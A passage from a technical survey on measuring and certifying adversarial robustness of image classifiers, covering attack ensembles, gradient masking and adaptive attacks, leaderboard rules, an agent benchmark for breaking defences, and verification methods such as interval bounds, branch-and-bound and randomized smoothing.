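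Pan and colleagues tested 105 $\ell_\infty$ models from RobustBench. Their attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. The reductions were small, mostly around 0.1 points. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model, robust accuracy went from 73.71% to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000. The largest reduction among the 50 models they list was 0.71 points.

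The relaxed limit explains the attack's small gain in strength, but apparently not its speed. Without relaxation, the attack's scores on the three leading CIFAR-10 models were within 0.04 points of AutoAttack's. Much of the speedup probably comes from leaving out Square Attack. On one network, Square Attack run alone needed 3,873 forward passes per image and left 74% accuracy, compared with 68% for targeted APGD. The new attack also restarts only on images where the model came close to an error.

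The gains are small, but they are not luck. On one network, the new attack succeeded on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed every time on 10 of them. On a second network, the new attack succeeded on 15 images that AutoAttack had missed and failed on 5 where AutoAttack had succeeded. Robust accuracy on the second network was 67.21% under the new attack, 67.31% under AutoAttack, and 67.16% when an image counted as robust only if both attacks failed on it.

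Scionis and colleagues choose which attacks to run within a fixed query budget. They collected seven minimum-distance attacks, with variants that aim at particular classes or restart from random points. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of queries that, per query, most reduces the gap between the mixture's results and those of the whole collection. They chose mixtures for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image using 17 models, and tested them on 13 others. Each larger mixture extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with a small budget and continue the same run later.

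The table compares the 12,000-query mixtures with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The second column uses an index based on the area under the whole robustness curve, and the other two columns use robust accuracy at the usual radius.

| Norm | At least as strong over the curve | At least as strong at the customary radius | Average score relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
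| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

For the usual $\ell_\infty$ score, AutoAttack thus remains slightly stronger, and it never needed as many as 12,000 queries. In $\ell_2$ the mixtures are clearly better, and even 4,000 queries were enough for them to match or beat AutoAttack at the usual radius on all 13 models. Scionis and colleagues found the largest gaps on ImageNet models trained for $\ell_\infty$ but tested in $\ell_2$. One of these had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the mixture. AutoAttack seems less reliable when a model is tested in a norm other than the one it was trained for.

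Giving attacks the same query limit makes their results comparable only if they are implemented equally well. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks under the same query limit. APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, on an index of how close an attack comes to the best known result. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

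Extra queries can only lower a model's score, so Scionis and colleagues reject a new model early if its score after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's score after all 12,000. The new model is certain to rank lower under their mixture of attacks, but it could still have the higher robust accuracy, because both scores are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the established model's score further. All seven attacks in the collection also rely on gradients, so a model that disrupts gradients could keep a high score at any query budget.

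## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A high score under attack can come from a weak attack instead of a robust model. A common cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. For example, the cross-entropy gradient of the model from Atzmon and colleagues was almost entirely zero.

### How gradients become useless

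*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three mechanisms by which a defence's design makes gradient masking unavoidable, which it calls shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and exploding or vanishing gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the model rounds its input. Suppose a developer tries to protect the five-point linear classifier by rounding each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The coordinates of the five inputs are already multiples of 0.1, so clean accuracy stays at 4/5. But a tiny change to an input no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD started from the original input never moves. At ε = 0.5 the attack finds no new errors and gives a robust accuracy of 4/5. The true figure is still 2/5, because the corners of the square where the classifier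 gets A and B wrong also have coordinates that are multiples of 0.1, and rounding leaves them unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues deal with this using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, including the rounding, but replaces the rounding step with a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient. Rounding changes its input very little, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. In the example, the attack then recovers the weights (2, 1), moves to the correct corners and finds both errors. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The replacement must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became far weaker or failed completely.

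Stochastic gradients occur when a model adds noise or randomly transforms each image. One gradient then describes only one random draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation, averages the gradient over several draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of the model's randomness:

$$\frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1)+\nabla_x f(x;r_2)+\cdots+\nabla_x f(x;r_n)}{n}.$$

Here $f(x;r)$ is the model's output on $x$ when the random draw is $r$.

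Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from a loop inside the model. Some defences repeatedly adjust the input to remove possible perturbations before classifying it. This loop acts like a very deep network, and the gradient can grow or shrink at every pass until it is useless. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that it leaves unchanged. If $g$ is the cleaning step, they look for a differentiable function $h$ with $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$, and run the attack on $z$.

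Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input in many random steps, has both of the last two problems. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its apparent robustness collapses when the attack computes gradients correctly and takes enough random samples, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026).

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for the model under test. Athalye and colleagues used such attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against an adversary with full access to the model, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, staying within the perturbation set that each defence's developers had chosen.

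Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences that hid their gradients, and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. Some developers had also combined their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the method alone. The remaining two defences used adversarial training and did not hide their gradients. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10, in line with its developers' claims, and a related method kept 15% against perturbations of about half the radius.

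Developers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence. They contacted all the developers. One team did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

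The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not reliably indicate success, so even maximizing it perfectly could miss an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues mostly looked for the one or two components a defence depended on, wrote a loss aimed at those, and followed its gradient. To get past detectors of adversarial examples, for instance, they often picked a natural image of another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image similar internal activations.

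Several developers added adversarial training to their defence, and the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone, although they had expected it to be stronger than either part. If a defence makes the training attack fail, the network trains on perturbations that are too easy and learns little from them.

Stronger attacks repeatedly lowered the measured robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues. In each layer, the network keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input changes which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by restarting the gradient-free Square Attack 30 times. On another network with the same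 mechanism, Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

### Checks that a reader can apply

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a model is masking its gradients, and most can be checked using only results that a careful evaluator would publish anyway. The table adds two checks, on the number of steps and on planted errors.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
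| Enlarge the radius | Accuracy keeps falling and reaches zero | The attack gets stuck, whatever its budget |
| Add steps and restarts | The score stops falling | The evaluator stopped too early |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps find more errors | The longer search gets trapped at a local maximum |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It does no better than the gradient-based one | The gradients are misleading |
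| Try 100,000 or more random points | They reveal no error that the attack missed | The gradients are misleading |
| Plant an adversarial example | The attack nearly always finds it | The attack misses errors that certainly exist |

The first check uses a radius so large that the maximum possible robust accuracy is known in advance. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, the adversary can turn every image the same mid-grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than the share of test images with that label, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1, the adversary can turn any image into any other, so a model that predicts more than one label has a robust accuracy of zero. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the attack has failed to find the worst-case perturbations.

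The rounded linear classifier fails this check because PGD from the original input gives 4/5 at any radius. It also fails the random-point check. A random point in the square succeeds against A about one time in nine and against B about one time in thirty, so a few hundred guesses would almost certainly reveal both errors. Random guessing is much less effective on a photograph with thousands of values, which is why the check uses so many points.

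A failed check means that the attack's result is unreliable. The model may still be robust, but the evaluator needs a better attack to find out. Passing every check does not prove that the attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist in 2019 and called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They warned that following it blindly would probably do more harm than good, because each item has to be considered in light of the particular defence.

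### Planting errors on purpose

Most of the checks compare one attack with another, so they can miss a weakness that all the attacks share. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test with a known answer. The evaluator turns the defended model into a two-label classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have at least one adversarial example within the ball. One way is to choose a perturbed image and retrain only the last layer to give that image the other label. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified model. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

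The attack that Sarkar and colleagues used to evaluate their defence succeeded 4% of the time. Freezing certain layers during testing and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised its success rate to 100%. An attack that is too weak can also pass the test, because the planted errors may be easier to find than the model's own. Some of the original evaluations in the paper passed even though a better attack existed.

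Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, instead plant examples before training. To make each canary, they take a training image that a reference model places near the boundary between two classes and replace its true label with the model's second choice. After adversarial training, they keep the canaries whose false labels the network has learned, and search within 8/255 of each for a perturbation that makes the network predict the true label. The table shows their results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with canaries making up 1% of the training set.

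| Training method | Robust accuracy on test images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.3% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

On the first network, an ordinary attack changed only 36.8% of correctly classified test images to a chosen wrong label. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation overlooks serious weaknesses, but the two rates they compare measure different things. An ordinary attack pushes a correct answer towards a wrong one, while the canary attack pushes a wrong answer towards the correct one, which the rest of the training data supports. They also chose canaries close to a boundary. A high recovery rate therefore does not show that the ordinary attack was weak or that the reported robust accuracy was too high.

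The audit might still reveal differences between training methods with similar scores, but the ranking depends on how one counts. The canaries are 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 500. Of all 500, the attack pushed back 307 for the first method, 315 for TRADES and 357 for MART, so by this count the first method does best and MART does worst. The audit requires retraining the model, so only someone with the training data can carry it out.

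### Attack paths and automated screening

PGD produces a series of images, and an evaluator can record what happens at each step. Durgule (2026) did this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* for three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at radii of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.2 |
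|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

During the attack, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose along nearly the same curve. Similar curves are to be expected here, because the attacks used ε = 0.1, where the networks' scores differ by only about two points. Durgule concludes from the curves that loss cannot rank models by robustness, but compares them with scores at ε = 0.2, where the networks differ by 60 points. The number of steps before the first error separated the three networks more clearly.

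The direction of the gradient is more informative. Durgule measured how well successive gradients agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, agreement averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Erratic gradients may therefore accompany real robustness, but they can also be a symptom of masking. The study used only PGD, with 20 steps and three restarts, so a gradient-free attack would help to distinguish these explanations.

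Talluri's AUTO-ART software tries to detect masking before running the attacks that need the most compute. It measures the average size of the gradient, the gap between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and gives a warning if at least two of these exceed their thresholds. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of masked models, but tested it on only 12 known cases and chose the gradient-size threshold to reach 92% on those same cases, so it could perform much worse on new models. The gradient-size check also looks for large gradients, so it would miss a model that rounds its inputs, which has a gradient of zero. For now, the software seems useful mainly for deciding which models to examine first.

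### MeanSparse and the "best known" score

The RobustBench leaderboard avoids many of these problems by restricting which models can enter. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero.
- The model must give the same output every time it receives the same input.
- The model must not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image.

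These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable on the excluded models, and that these models often make attacks harder without being much more robust. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they would lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared. Developers must also publish a paper about their method and share the trained model.

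AutoAttack can miss errors even on models admitted to the leaderboard, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues introduced this rule because of the k-winners-take-all network.

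*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that satisfies the three conditions but still hides part of the gradient. The method inserts an operator before each activation function of an adversarially trained network, without further training. It computes each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set. The operator then replaces any value within $\alpha\sigma$ of $\mu$ with $\mu$ and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for clean images but are useful to an attacker.

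With $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$, values of 0.20 and 0.24 both become 0. The gradient at 0.20 is zero, so it gives an ordinary attack no direction in which to move the value. But 0.26 passes through unchanged, so raising the input from 0.24 to 0.26 raises the output from 0 to 0.26. An attack with BPDA can treat the operator as having a slope of 1, so it keeps moving the value and may get it past the edge of the band.

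Amini and colleagues recognised that their operator masks gradients and ran further tests on a smaller network. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the operator raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack, which lowered accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, compared with 51.6% for the network without the operator. The adaptive attack was probably weaker than BPDA, because it penalised any change to the values inside the band, including changes that would push them out of it.

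Adding the MeanSparse operator to the CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a record at the time. RobustBench now lists a best known robust accuracy of 73.10% for the combination, measured using the two versions of APGD with BPDA. This is 0.61 points below the original model's score. Two other entries show the same pattern.

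| Addition | Original model, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The neural ODE block solves a differential equation. The model with this block scored lower when evaluators computed perturbations on the original model, which lacks the block, and applied them to the modified one. This method doesn't use the block's gradients.

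The usual checks would not have caught the error in MeanSparse's score. On the smaller network, accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew, and APGD left 50.4% of images correctly classified, far fewer than the 60.3% left by Square Attack. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's results as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and the k-winners-take-all network, but not for either MeanSparse entry. The checks seem to detect attacks that fail outright but are poor at catching an error of two or three points, which is enough to change which model ranks first.

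In April 2026, the AutoAttack score and the best known score differed by more than half a point for only four of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ranking. That is reassuring for plain adversarial training, which most entries use. For a model with an unusual component, the two scores may match only because nobody has tried an adaptive attack.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate them. Language-model agents have since begun to do so. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation radius and 1,000 images, and must write a program that generates adversarial examples. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy under attack falls below half of its clean accuracy.

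The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, or 21%. The agents had to work in four stages, which shows where this one got stuck.

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

In twenty of the failures, the agent never computed a gradient, mostly because the code that processed the images was complicated. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, succeeded 75% of the time on 24 defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. Masked gradients were the main obstacle for agents that reached the final stages, and none worked out how to get around them.

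These results date from March 2025, and agents have become much stronger since, so the 21% probably understates what current agents can do. Messy code is a problem for human evaluators too. Carlini and colleagues began with 211 papers that linked to code for a defence, and could not get most of the implementations to run after spending a few hours on each. For those defences, a reader has little evidence of robustness beyond the results of the developers' own attack.

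## Proving a lower bound on robust accuracy

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a lower bound, the evaluator has to prove, one test example at a time, that no allowed perturbation causes an error. An attack's failure to find an error doesn't prove this, as *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows with an image of a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no error within 0.1 of the image, but an exhaustive search found an altered version that the network classified as a two.

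### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer at every point of a perturbation set. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that this establishes stability, not correctness. A model that mistakes a dog for a cat can have a perfectly valid certificate for "cat". Certified accuracy therefore counts a test example only if the model classifies it correctly and has a certificate for its whole perturbation set. This gives a fixed order:

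$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

A correctly classified example with a certificate has no errors in its perturbation set, so it counts towards robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is therefore at most robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack, because attacks can miss errors. This order is guaranteed only if all three figures describe the same model, test examples and perturbation set. If an attack finds an error in a certified example's perturbation set, the certifier or the attack has a bug.

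A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a radius and searches for a proof that the model makes no errors within that radius of the input. It is sound if it never certifies an input that has an error within the radius. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an adversarial example. Incomplete verifiers are faster but may return "unknown" even when the model is robust. To keep the lower bound valid, evaluators count unknown examples as failures. Gowal and colleagues did this for every image that their solvers could not settle within the time limit.

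### Why exact verification is hard

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output $\max(0,a)$ for an input $a$. A ReLU is either active and passes $a$ on unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is a linear function, and standard software can find its lowest score exactly. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

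In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. They start from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. They then build a network in which each clause has a small group of neurons that outputs 1 if the clause is satisfied, and a final neuron adds up these outputs. The total can reach the number of clauses only if some input satisfies them all. A program that could quickly verify any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

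Verifying a network does not always take as long as the worst case. Katz and colleagues were able to prove several properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, because their program could ignore many of the neurons during the search.

### Interval bound propagation on a two-neuron network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast, incomplete method. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and computes these intervals layer by layer. For example, take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

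$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2+2.2.$$

The model outputs +1 if the score $s$ is positive. The test input (1, 0) has label +1 and score 1 − 1 + 2.2 = 2.2. The adversary may move each coordinate by up to 1.

Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ turns these into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

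where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative endpoint with 0.

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| $s$ | 2.2 | 3 | −0.8 to 5.2 |

The interval for $s$ includes negative numbers, so IBP gives no certificate. Yet the network classifies every point in the square correctly, with a lowest score of 0.2 at points such as (1, −1). A score of −0.8 would require $h_1=0$ and $h_2=3$ at the same time, but $h_2$ reaches 3 only at (2, −1), where $h_1$ is 1. The IBP bound is too low because it allows the two neurons to vary independently. At radius 0.5 the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.2, which certifies the prediction, although the true minimum is 1.2.

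With more than two classes, the verifier has to show that the correct logit stays above every other one. The simplest way is to check that the lower limit of the correct logit exceeds the upper limit of each wrong one. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the subtraction of one logit from the other into the last layer, so that the effects of hidden values that raise both logits partly cancel.

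IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can use it at every training step. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the worst-case logits correct, and found that IBP's loose bounds became fairly tight as the networks adapted. In 2018 this raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%.

### Linear bounds and branching

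A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $a$ lies between −1 and 3, its output is never above $\tfrac34(a+1)$, the line through the two endpoints, and never below $\alpha a$, for any slope α from 0 to 1. To bound $s$ from below, the verifier uses the lower line for $h_1$ and the upper line for $h_2$, which enters with a minus sign:

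$$s\ \ge\ \alpha(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac34(x_1-x_2+1)+2.2.$$

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum over the square is at a corner. With α = 1, the minimum is −0.3. With α = ¾, the $x_1$ terms cancel, leaving $1.5x_2+1.45$, and the minimum is −0.05. Every slope gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the slope that gives the highest minimum, for example by gradient ascent.

Even the best slope narrowly fails here, so the verifier branches. It splits the problem according to the state of one neuron, in this case $h_2$:

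- If $x_1-x_2\le0$, then $h_2=0$ and $s=h_1+2.2\ge2.2$.
- If $x_1-x_2\ge0$, then $h_2=x_1-x_2$ exactly. Using α = 1 for the other neuron gives $s\ge2x_2+2.2\ge0.2$.

The score is positive in both cases, which completes the certificate. The bound of 0.2 is also the true minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on $s$ at radius 1 | Largest radius it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.8 | 0.60 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.3 | 0.90 |
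| Linear bounds, best α | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.2 | 1.10 |

(Each method works at any radius below the one shown, and at 1.10 the score reaches zero.)

On a larger network, branch-and-bound repeats these steps. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the cases whose bound is positive, and splits the others on further neurons. A neuron whose input interval excludes zero has a known state, so the verifier does not need to split on it. The number of cases can still double with each split, so evaluators set a time limit.

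### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in July 2026 with thirteen tools. The organisers ran all of them on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task had a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups, and the organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool in each group got 100.

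| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branching, and runs them on a graphics processor. Vibecheck uses similar techniques. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

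SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so branching seems to matter most for proofs. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of branching, because the designers of some task groups had removed images that plain linear bounds could certify, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

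Solving 94% of the tasks does not mean certifying 94% of images on a typical network, because many tasks have nothing to do with images, and designers choose networks and radii that verifiers have some chance of handling. One group of tasks uses image transformers with only two or three layers, a radius of 1/255 and a clean accuracy of about 60%. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 task groups in the main track.

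### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Some networks come with certificates that need no separate verifier. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Ld$. A classifier that decides by the sign of one score $s$ therefore keeps its answer within a distance of $|s|/L$. For several classes and $\ell_2$ distance, Brau and colleagues give the radius

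$$R=\frac{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits. If $L$ is known, one run of the model gives both the answer and the certificate.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$ for the whole network. In the two-neuron network, the hidden weights stretch a vector by at most a factor of √2, the ReLUs by 1 and the output weights by √2, so $L=2$. Dividing the score of 2.2 by $L$ gives a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 1.1, and the nearest error is 1.105 away.

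The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants tends to greatly overestimate the constant of an ordinary deep network, which makes the certified radius tiny. Developers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. They also train for a large gap between the logits. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a logit gap of 10.2, but a change to the image of about 0.07 was enough to close it. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24.

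Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz-based networks to between one and two billion parameters and reported record $\ell_2$ certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 among such methods. Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

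### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They turn any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

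Each value in the image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose that $f$ chooses the top class with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than ½. Then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

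When an adversary shifts the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies may land where $f$ gives another answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift, between the top class and the rest. The top class's probability then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above ½ as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The proof doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so $f$ can be a network of any size.

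Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$, using a method that overstates the true probability at most 0.1% of the time.
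4. If $p$ is above ½, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.5 and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. The bound $p$ is always a little lower than the observed share. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, $p$ is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the true probability could still be slightly below 1. A class with probability $q$ wins every vote with probability $q^{100{,}000}$, which equals 0.001 when

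$$q=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993.$$

$\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is about 3.81, so the radius is about 1.9. This is the largest radius that this many samples can certify at σ = 0.5, even if $f$ gives the same answer to every input. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

These are $\ell_2$ radii, but a large enough one also covers an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The corners of the CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255 are 1.74 from its centre in $\ell_2$ distance, so a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 1.9 covers the whole ball. To reach 1.74 at σ = 0.5, $p$ must be about 0.99975, so fewer than 25 of 100,000 votes can go to other classes.

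More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet results from 2019, measured on 500 images.

| σ | Clean accuracy of the smoothed model | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$. A company that certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ alone, to avoid running it many times per image, has no guarantee. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates, which would change certified accuracy by only 0.1 points.

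In practice, $g$ also estimates the majority from a limited number of samples, and it abstains when the vote is too close. An adversary who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close to a tie and make $g$ abstain often. If abstentions count as errors, the evaluator needs a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

### Reporting the interval between proof and attack

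An evaluator who runs both a verifier and an attack can sort the test examples into those proved correct, those with a known error, and those left undecided. Robust accuracy is then at least the share proved correct and at most that share plus the undecided share.

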